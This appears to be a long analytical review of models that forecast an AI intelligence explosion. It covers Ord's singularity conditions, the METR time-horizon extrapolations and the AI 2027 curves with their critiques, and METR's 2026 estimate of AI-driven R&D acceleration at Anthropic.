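Ord replaces the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). Growth is superexponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. A singularity requires more than that. The time A takes to climb from its starting level A₀ to infinity is

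t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

and this has to be finite. It is finite for every power above 1. For f(A) = A log A it is infinite, so the growth rate rises for ever but A is finite at every date. This is the double exponential that Moravec and Kurzweil had already considered.

The function A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as that number grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Ord finds this plausible but concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth outside it.

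Even so, the choice of function affects forecasts long before anything becomes infinite. The table compares two rules that behave the same way at the start. Under both, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. Each 1 per cent rise in A at first raises the growth rate by 0.39 per cent, which is Chan and colleagues' central value for λ−β.

| | dA/dt proportional to A^1.39 | dA/dt proportional to A(1 + 0.39 log A) |
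|---|---|---|
| Level after 6 months | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Level after 12 months | 26 | 15 |
| Level after 16 months | 4,100 | 63 |
| Level after 24 months | infinite since month 17 | 3,900 |
| Progress ten times as fast | after 15 months | after 38 months |

(Chan and colleagues' figure for the tenfold acceleration was 17 months, because they let growth speed up once per doubling instead of continuously.)

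After six months the two paths are about 3 per cent apart, a gap too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect. The power law makes an explosion look too close if the feedback weakens as A rises, as in the right-hand column, and too far off if the feedback strengthens.

Every paper that uses the power law states it. Its side effect was less obvious, although Aghion and colleagues had distinguished the two kinds of explosion in 2017, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) offered conditions for certifying or ruling out a singularity. Tadepalli says explicitly that his condition for an explosion is also the condition for a singularity. The usual reply, which Chan and colleagues share, is that the infinity only marks where the equation breaks down. This addresses the infinity but not the difference between 15 and 38 months.

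### Instant feedback

In the research equation, research speeds up as soon as A rises. In practice, somebody first has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. It can be seconds when an AI agent rewrites the software that gives it tools and instructions, months when a developer trains a new model, and decades when engineers replace the machines that print chips.

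Ord therefore describes progress as a series of rounds. Round n takes time T_n and adds ΔA_n to capability. His singularity theorem says that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains add up to more than any finite total. In symbols, the two conditions are

Σ T_n < ∞ and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

If only finitely many rounds have finished by some date, and each added a finite amount, capability is still finite. If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their combined gains have no upper limit, capability passes every finite level before that time is up.

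A singularity requires both conditions. If every round takes at least some fixed time, whether three months or a minute, there is no singularity, however large the gains. But the gains can shrink towards zero and still produce one. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability, the singularity arrives after about a century.

The theorem also means that shrinking doubling times need not imply a singularity. Suppose every round takes three months and squares the level of A, which goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The doubling time falls from 0.9 months to 0.45 and then 0.23, and it keeps halving, but A never becomes infinite. The power-law model has no rounds, so doubling times that shrink in this way would imply a singularity in that model.

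Rising growth rates don't prove there will be a singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After a year it is about 1,300 times its starting level, and it stays finite at every date.

These three figures do not fit the power law, under which the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by the same amount every month. The reciprocals of 10 and 20 per cent are 10 and 5, so the next would be 0, and growth would be infinite in the third month. A power-law path with 10 per cent growth in the first month and 30 in the third must have 15 in the second, and it reaches infinity in the fourth. An analyst would need to measure growth in the second month to within a few percentage points to distinguish growth that is approaching a singularity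 from growth that never reaches one.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay to the research equation. Research labour depends on A as it stood some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on A now. The paper proves that any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central values, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still far faster than exponential growth. The delay also slows early growth. If the loop starts from steady growth with a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress takes about 36 months to become ten times as fast, compared with 15 months when feedback is instant.

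Li and colleagues also dropped the assumption that progress is smooth. In another version of their model, with no delay, improvements arrive at random, more often as A rises. Randomness leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes the date of the singularity uncertain even if every parameter is known exactly, so an interval around r would not capture this spread. If each improvement raises A by 1 per cent, 90 per cent of the simulated dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. They present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how large a typical improvement is.

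Assuming instant feedback overstates the speed of an intelligence explosion, as some of the modellers said early on. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined the delay caused by retraining. If software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles, a developer can use a sixth doubling to also halve the length of training runs, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

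This reassuring figure assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for some time before AI takes over. In a spreadsheet model where AI takes over suddenly, retraining lengthens the time to infinity from 5 months to 16 if the latest run lasted 100 days, and roughly doubles it if the run lasted 30 days. The model still reaches infinity because it assumes continuous retraining, with no minimum length for a round.

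Forethought adds that some improvements, such as better prompts or cheaper ways to run a model, need no retraining. This answers Li and colleagues well, because their proof does not cover systems with a second, instantaneous feedback channel. It answers Ord less well, because he accepts that very short loops exist but argues that each improves only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of gains if the rest stayed the same.

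He thinks it more likely that generation times fall towards machine speed and then level off. Growth would be superexponential while they fell, then exponential at a much higher rate, and would slow as AI approached some limit on capability. The exponential stage could still be extreme. If each generation took a week and was 10 per cent better than the last, AI would improve about 140-fold in a year.

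A proof that there is no singularity is not very reassuring, because progress could still be very fast. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. In an interview recorded in July 2026 with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he says recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't rule one out.

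### The choice of scale

All these models represent A as a number, and the choice of measure can change the shape of its growth over time. Chess program ratings are the clearest example. Each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a 400-point difference corresponds to tenfold odds. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line while its strength grows exponentially, by about a third each year.

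The scale also affects estimates. If the program's developers put in the same effort every year, fitting the research equation to strengths would give β = 0, which means ideas are not getting harder to find. Fitting it to ratings from the same games would give β = 1.

Taking the logarithm of a measure preserves a singularity and its date, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does, and a singularity in one is then a singularity in the other. But taking the logarithm doesn't always preserve superexponential growth. For example, e^(0.05t²) is superexponential, but its logarithm, 0.05t², grows more slowly than any exponential. Whether AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the choice between a measure and its logarithm.

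Measures differ, and one that engineers often use, the mean time between failures, can reach infinity harmlessly. A system that fails at random once every 10 hours on average has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through an hour's work without a failure. At once every 100 hours, the chance is 99 per cent. If the mean time between failures went to infinity on some date, the chance would reach 100 per cent that day. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how a system is described and disappears under another description.

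METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, at any length. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, so an infinite horizon would not imply unlimited intelligence. The time horizon also measures task length rather than how fast AI works, so a rising horizon need not shorten the generation time.

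The models built on algorithmic efficiency avoid part of this problem. In their feedback loop, A has a natural unit because the number of AI researchers is proportional to it, and replacing A with its logarithm would change that relationship. Tadepalli, whose A is the general level of technology, says that it has no natural units and relies only on ratios that do not depend on the choice of units.

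But efficiency is a narrow measure. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at tasks without such a check. Even a completed singularity in efficiency might therefore leave AI below human level at some kinds of work.

### Many weak researchers for one strong one

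Using efficiency avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but the basic equation then assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible, and his own model rules out such substitution for tasks that AI cannot do at all. For tasks it can do, his model still allows substitution, so doing a task superbly counts the same as doing it adequately at low cost. He states this assumption openly and argues that it is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

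Counting AI copies as ordinary researchers overstates their contribution while AI systems are weaker than good human researchers. If the systems become better than any human, the same method may understate their contribution, because even a large number of ordinary researchers might be unable to do the same work.

Modellers can reduce the problem by converting ability into numbers of researchers in small steps. Suppose a slightly better researcher is worth two ordinary ones, and a researcher one equal step above that is worth two of the slightly better ones. A researcher ten steps up is then worth 1,024 ordinary ones. This assumes that each step keeps doubling a researcher's value, but not that 1,024 ordinary researchers could match the best one. Differences between human researchers provide some evidence about the first few steps, but there is no evidence about the steps above the best human.

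Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that AI already does research as well as people do, and let only its efficiency improve. Ord replies that this describes an efficiency or labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. It may still be "something of a lower bound", because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines the two.

The argument is sound if its starting point is right, because an additional option cannot make the best available strategy worse. But if AI is still poor at some essential research tasks, the model begins with more research labour than exists. It can also overshoot if feedback takes months or if r is too high, for example because the measured efficiency gains depended on growing hardware. Given everything else it assumes, the model is a lower bound only on what better researchers would add. Ord notes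 that a model of rising intelligence is still missing.

### Human research as a guide to AI research

Nearly all the estimates of r come from research that people led. So do Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. Applying these estimates to AI researchers assumes that their research would respond to effort as human research did, and that the elasticities would stay constant far outside the range of the data.

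The second assumption extends the estimates far beyond the observed data. At the growth rate that Ho and Whitfill report, OpenAI's staff grew about twelvefold between 2022 and 2025. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses the same elasticities for a workforce of millions and a 360-fold gain in efficiency.

A small drift in one exponent can undo the result. Suppose λ and β start at Chan and colleagues' values of 1.40 and 1.01, and β rises by 0.1 after each doubling of efficiency. The first doubling makes progress 31 per cent faster, the second 22 per cent, the third 14 per cent and the fourth 6 per cent. After that, progress slows, having peaked at just under twice its starting pace and never reached ten times. An analyst who measured r over the first doubling would have found 1.39, which was correct at the time but would not have revealed the later slowdown.

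There are reasons to expect drift in both directions. AI's wide reading might make ideas easier to find for a while, as Aghion and colleagues suggested. But developers now improve their training data with human work, such as good writing and expert demonstrations. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that this supply runs out once AI is better than the people who produce it. AI would then have to create better data than any that exists, which Forethought expects to slow an explosion but not stop it.

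Modellers have been fairly open about this problem. Tadepalli states that he assumes constant elasticities. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say the effect of more capable AI models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the model they built with seven other economists, and they call its calibration "very loose". Davidson and Houlden let r vary in Forethought's simulation.

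The best defence of using human records is that no better ones existed when most of these estimates were made. Ord accepts that a measured r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole path from the starting level to infinity, and strong feedback over one stretch can offset weaker feedback over another. The measurements are also rough, and very small differences can change the outcome near the threshold. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, close enough to the threshold of 1 that a slight change in the exponents would reverse the result.

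## Where does a drawn curve still decide the conclusion?

A forecast can start from good measurements and still get its conclusion from a curve that someone chose. One way to test for this is to keep the data, change the assumed curve and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Many forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The estimated growth rate depends on which years are included. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at a little over four months. The blog post *METR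 Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending, presumably because developers can't keep raising that share.

METR also began to run out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR had them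 design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. The time it takes to reach longer horizons depends on what happens to the later doublings:

| Horizon | Each doubling takes 10% more time | The same time | 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 15 months | 13.5 months | 12 months |
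| 2,000 hours (a year of work) | 38 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years of work) | 67 months | 41 months | 26 months |

The fastest and slowest curves reach a month of work only about three months apart, so the choice of curve doesn't change the conclusion that a system with that horizon is about a year away. They reach ten years of work more than three years apart. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, before the exponential curve reaches ten years.

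Over short forecasts, the choice of doubling time matters more than the shape of the curve. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, the older figure, reaching a month-long horizon takes about 24 months.

Errors in the starting point matter too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, that shifts every date in the table by about five months. The available data could not show whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

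METR has also revised its own analysis. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier ones by less. A 20 per cent reduction equals only about 1.3 months of growth, but because the error grew with the horizon, it also changed the slope of the trend.

METR's fit also assumes that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if AI improved at a steady rate, its horizon would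 grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that. So a bend in the horizon curve does not by itself show that progress has sped up, which is an example of Ord's point about the choice of measure.

The dates also apply only to work like METR's tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

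### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended METR's trend to support the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast started with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and its central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months.

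Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, 45 per cent to superexponential growth and 10 per cent to slowing growth. Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10 per cent. In the superexponential case, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. They also disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years.

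These central values alone, counted from March 2025, give the following dates:

| Horizon needed | Exponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

(The full model also includes a speed-up from AI that helps with research, which brings the dates forward, and some smaller adjustments.)

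Changing the curve moves Lifland's date by three years with the same measurements. It moves Jurkovic's by only 16 months, because the curves diverge less before they reach Jurkovic's shorter target.

The blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to the superexponential curve. Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The original model also used a fixed value for the 10 per cent reduction instead of a range.

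He then fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They fit almost equally well, but one predicts an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. This is a clear failure of the test, which is not surprising with only 11 data points.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when AI would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The curve needs a ceiling, which they assumed was about 2.0. Moving it by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year. But titotal pointed out that AI would never reach the target if the ceiling were 1.4, and that when he estimated the ceiling from the data, scores were already close to it. The simulation used ranges that the forecasters had set themselves rather than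 the fitted dates, though Lifland said the fit had "informed" those ranges.

The best-known graph of the forecast did not come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, whereas the model used 10 per cent, and Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough idea. The mismatch caused confusion in August 2025, when tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. But the central values above give only about an hour by then, on either curve and before any speed-up from AI research, so the GPT-5 result was much stronger evidence against the graph than against the model.

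### The authors' reply

Lifland's May 2025 revision of the model moved his median date from August 2027 to February 2029. Thirteen of those 18 months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. Another five came from making superexponential growth more likely at long horizons than at short ones. Putting a range around the 10 per cent figure added only one month, so leaving the range out had mattered less to the median than titotal's criticism suggests.

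One of titotal's findings had a larger effect. The model had to fill in how much AI speeds up research over time, from a factor of about 1.1 at the start to Lifland's estimate of 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. At the halfway point, the code used a factor of 3.06, but the intended formula gives 1.87. Both curves have the same endpoints, but the code's curve made the median arrival date about nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project reports that all the corrections together moved the median to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent.

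The group kept the superexponential curve and now thinks it should have had more than 45 per cent of the weight. If AI eventually does better than people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. For the horizon to become infinite at a finite level of effective compute, it must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group adds that very long tasks draw on similar skills to one another, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on them may come more suddenly.

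It also answers the objection about nanoseconds. If doublings get easier as the horizon lengthens, a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. On the original curve, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling, not 4.5 months. This answer is good, but it assumes that difficulty falls in the same way across the whole range.

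The argument from infinite horizons is a reason to expect a bend somewhere, but a much weaker reason to expect one between 15 minutes and a month. The group concedes that growth might stay nearly exponential until just before the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland tried to estimate the bend by comparing how hard different steps felt, without knowing what his answers implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling of the horizon takes 0.93 times as much effective compute as the last, measured on a logarithmic scale. Comparing weeks with years implied 0.7.

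If effective compute grew steadily and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months with a constant factor of 0.93, or after 15 months with a factor of 0.7. The group settled on a median of 0.92 for its later AI Futures Model, partly because 0.7 fits past data badly. The data therefore rule out some curves, but the choice among the rest can still move the date by years.

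### School ages on a compute chart

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a chart of effective compute rising over time in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. A second axis compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. The data for compute are much better than the data for this scale of human abilities. Aschenbrenner concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

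The compute axis is based on public estimates. GPT-4 took about 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and studies of image classifiers and language models suggest that algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year. After 2023 the line is an extrapolation. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to rise another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, which matches the upper end of his range for computing (1,000-fold) multiplied by his best guess for algorithms (100-fold). His yearly trends in computing and algorithmic efficiency alone would give a 10,000-fold increase in four years.

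The school ages are judgements. They have some support for past models, because GPT-4 did better than most high-school students on many exams. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *AGI by 2027?* that GPT-4 did some things better than a high-school student and others worse, and did few of them reliably. He would not have hired it for most jobs that high-school students do. Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed".

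Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates such a scale. GPT-4 scored about one human standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. From this, Redwood Research infers a gain of roughly one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with large error bars.

Extended over a 100,000-fold increase, even this one comparison implies a gain of anywhere from 3.3 to 5 standard deviations. Someone who started at the human median would become the best of about 2,300 people with the smaller gain, and the best of about 3.5 million with the larger. Either gain could be called a jump as large as the one from preschool to high school, but the two would have very different effects on AI research.

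Aschenbrenner's date may still turn out to be about right, given how much of Anthropic's research and development AI was already doing by August 2026. If so, the credit would go to his judgement about what more compute would bring, because he could not have worked out from the measured line where on it to write "AI researcher".

### How far can software improve?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought depends on how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits, which is even harder to observe. Nobody has measured this, or the gap in Davidson's earlier model. Davidson explained in a comment that he had interviewed people about how efficiency might improve beyond the level of the human brain, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. He allowed for further fundamental improvements after a reviewer suggested them.

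The assumed limit on software improvement can determine how large an explosion gets, whatever the value of r. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, ten years of AI progress on fixed hardware requires about twenty years of software progress. If efficiency normally triples each year, that is a gain of about 3.5 billion-fold, which is possible if the limit is ten billion-fold but not if it is a millionfold.

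A forecast of a smaller explosion is much less sensitive to the assumed limit. Three years of AI progress requires only about a 730-fold gain in efficiency. Suppose AI makes research eight times as fast, λ is 0.3, and r starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero at the limit, in line with their median values. In the first year, efficiency then rises about 3,000-fold if the limit is a millionfold and about 9,000-fold if it is ten billion-fold. Either gain is enough for three years of progress, so the conclusion holds under both limits. After two years the gains are about 40,000-fold and a millionfold, so by then the choice of limit matters a great deal.

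Davidson told critics that a wider range for the limit would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. It would also put more probability on close limits, unless only the top of the range were raised.

### Is a stated guess better than none?

The AI Futures Project defends its curves partly on practical grounds. People have to make decisions that depend on when powerful AI arrives, such as whether to spend years at law school, and someone who ignores the question is in effect assuming the date is far off. Writing down a curve at least shows which assumption a decision depends on.

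In his critique, titotal declined to offer his own model because he thought a precise forecast would only add to overconfidence. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group agrees with this advice but finds it hard to apply without numbers. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years will plan differently from someone who gives some weight to company executives' short forecasts, though both could call themselves extremely uncertain.

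Published curves also let readers run the test themselves. *The practical value of flawed models* describes the superexponential curve as suspicious and sets its probability to about zero in the AI 2027 code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely calculations and graphs must match past data, and that titotal's standard is too strict in several places. Requiring close validation for a forecast of something that has never happened would rule out nearly every model, including those that predict slow progress.

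Lifland and Jurkovic themselves added a note in December 2025 that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland's May 2025 revision was more useful to readers because it plotted the forecasts with and without the superexponential curve, so anyone who rejects the curve can see the forecasts without it.

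## How did the models fare against the acceleration measured in 2026?

Few of the models yield forecasts that could be checked in 2026. The growth models mostly project decades ahead, and Chan and colleagues, like Davidson and Houlden, calculated what would happen once AI had taken over research completely. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to replace the model behind *AI 2027*, is an exception because its simulations give the pace of AI progress at every date. In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster progress had become at Anthropic and how much of this was due to AI. The speed-up implied by METR's estimates was larger than in almost all of the model's simulations.

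### Coding, then research taste

In the model, AI helps research in two ways. It writes the code for experiments, which lets researchers run more of them. It also acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results, which makes each one more valuable. Both kinds of help increase with effective compute, and faster research makes effective compute grow faster in turn. The group forecasts the dates of several milestones, including these:

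- An Automated Coder is so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good that a company would sooner rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

The original version used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that nobody knows what horizon such a system would have, and that people disagree about how much the horizon's growth is speeding up. They added two alternative ways to set this requirement, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers). The launch post, *AI Futures Timelines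 and Takeoff Model* (2025), had expressed doubts about using revenue because it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to general AI.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made engineers twice as fast in August, that the uplift's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would delay it by a year. Kokotajlo's evidence supported values from 1.04 to 4, so he chose 2 by judgement.

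The three forecasters combined these methods with their other views and gave the following dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

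Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 when the model came out. Three months later the AI Futures Project moved it to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its time horizons. In August the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The three methods of forecasting an Automated Coder gave similar dates, and the group found this somewhat encouraging.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

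METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

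Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate the returns to research at Anthropic. The published case relies mainly on benchmarks, in particular Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

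| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the same models | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. All the figures concern well-specified tasks. The 95 per cent interval is too narrow to express METR's uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The METR team was also not unanimous about the overall judgement.

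The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only public models, one can argue that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise rose at its old pace. Unreleased internal models make a single jump much less plausible, but they fit a jump combined with faster growth quite well. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

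METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI assistance probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Eighty per cent of a 90 per cent increase in pace is 72 per cent, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The guess of 80 per cent is harder to defend than the acceleration itself. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and no one attributed that speed-up to coding agents. Anthropic's models show a single speed-up of similar size about a year later, which could be the result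 of the same change in training methods.

METR's account could still be right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance kept it going. But the public scores rise in a roughly straight line after the break. If AI's contribution grew over that year while the total pace stayed about the same, the contribution of everything else must have shrunk by about the same amount. This is possible if the easy gains from reinforcement learning were running out, but it would be something of a coincidence for the two changes to offset each other.

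Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but thinks METR gives it too much of the credit. More productive researchers can use more computing for experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to provide it. He uses a rule in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

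If software normally provides half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to advance 2.4 times as fast. If only labour increases, it must rise about 4.9-fold. If computing increases in the same proportion, both need to rise only 2.4-fold. The extra labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which reduces AI's share from METR's 80 per cent to about 44 per cent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

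Only the part of the speed-up due to labour is relevant to a software intelligence explosion, because hardware is fixed by definition. AI arguably caused the extra computing too, by making it worth buying, and that is relevant if the question is why Anthropic sped up.

### Filtering the simulations

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within five days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated the same AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 and compared it with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4 per cent. The 1.7 figure was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had described as somewhat too fast only three months earlier.

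The size of the forecasting error depends on whether METR's central estimates are right. If the true acceleration was 1.4, the figure for all developers, and AI caused 80 per cent of it, the AI-driven speed-up was about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so this would be at the top of his range.

To update the forecast, the group ran the simulation many times with the same equations and input ranges, then discarded the paths that did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's ranges, fewer than 4% of paths have a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026, so the updated forecast comes from a small minority of paths in which several inputs probably had unusual values at once.

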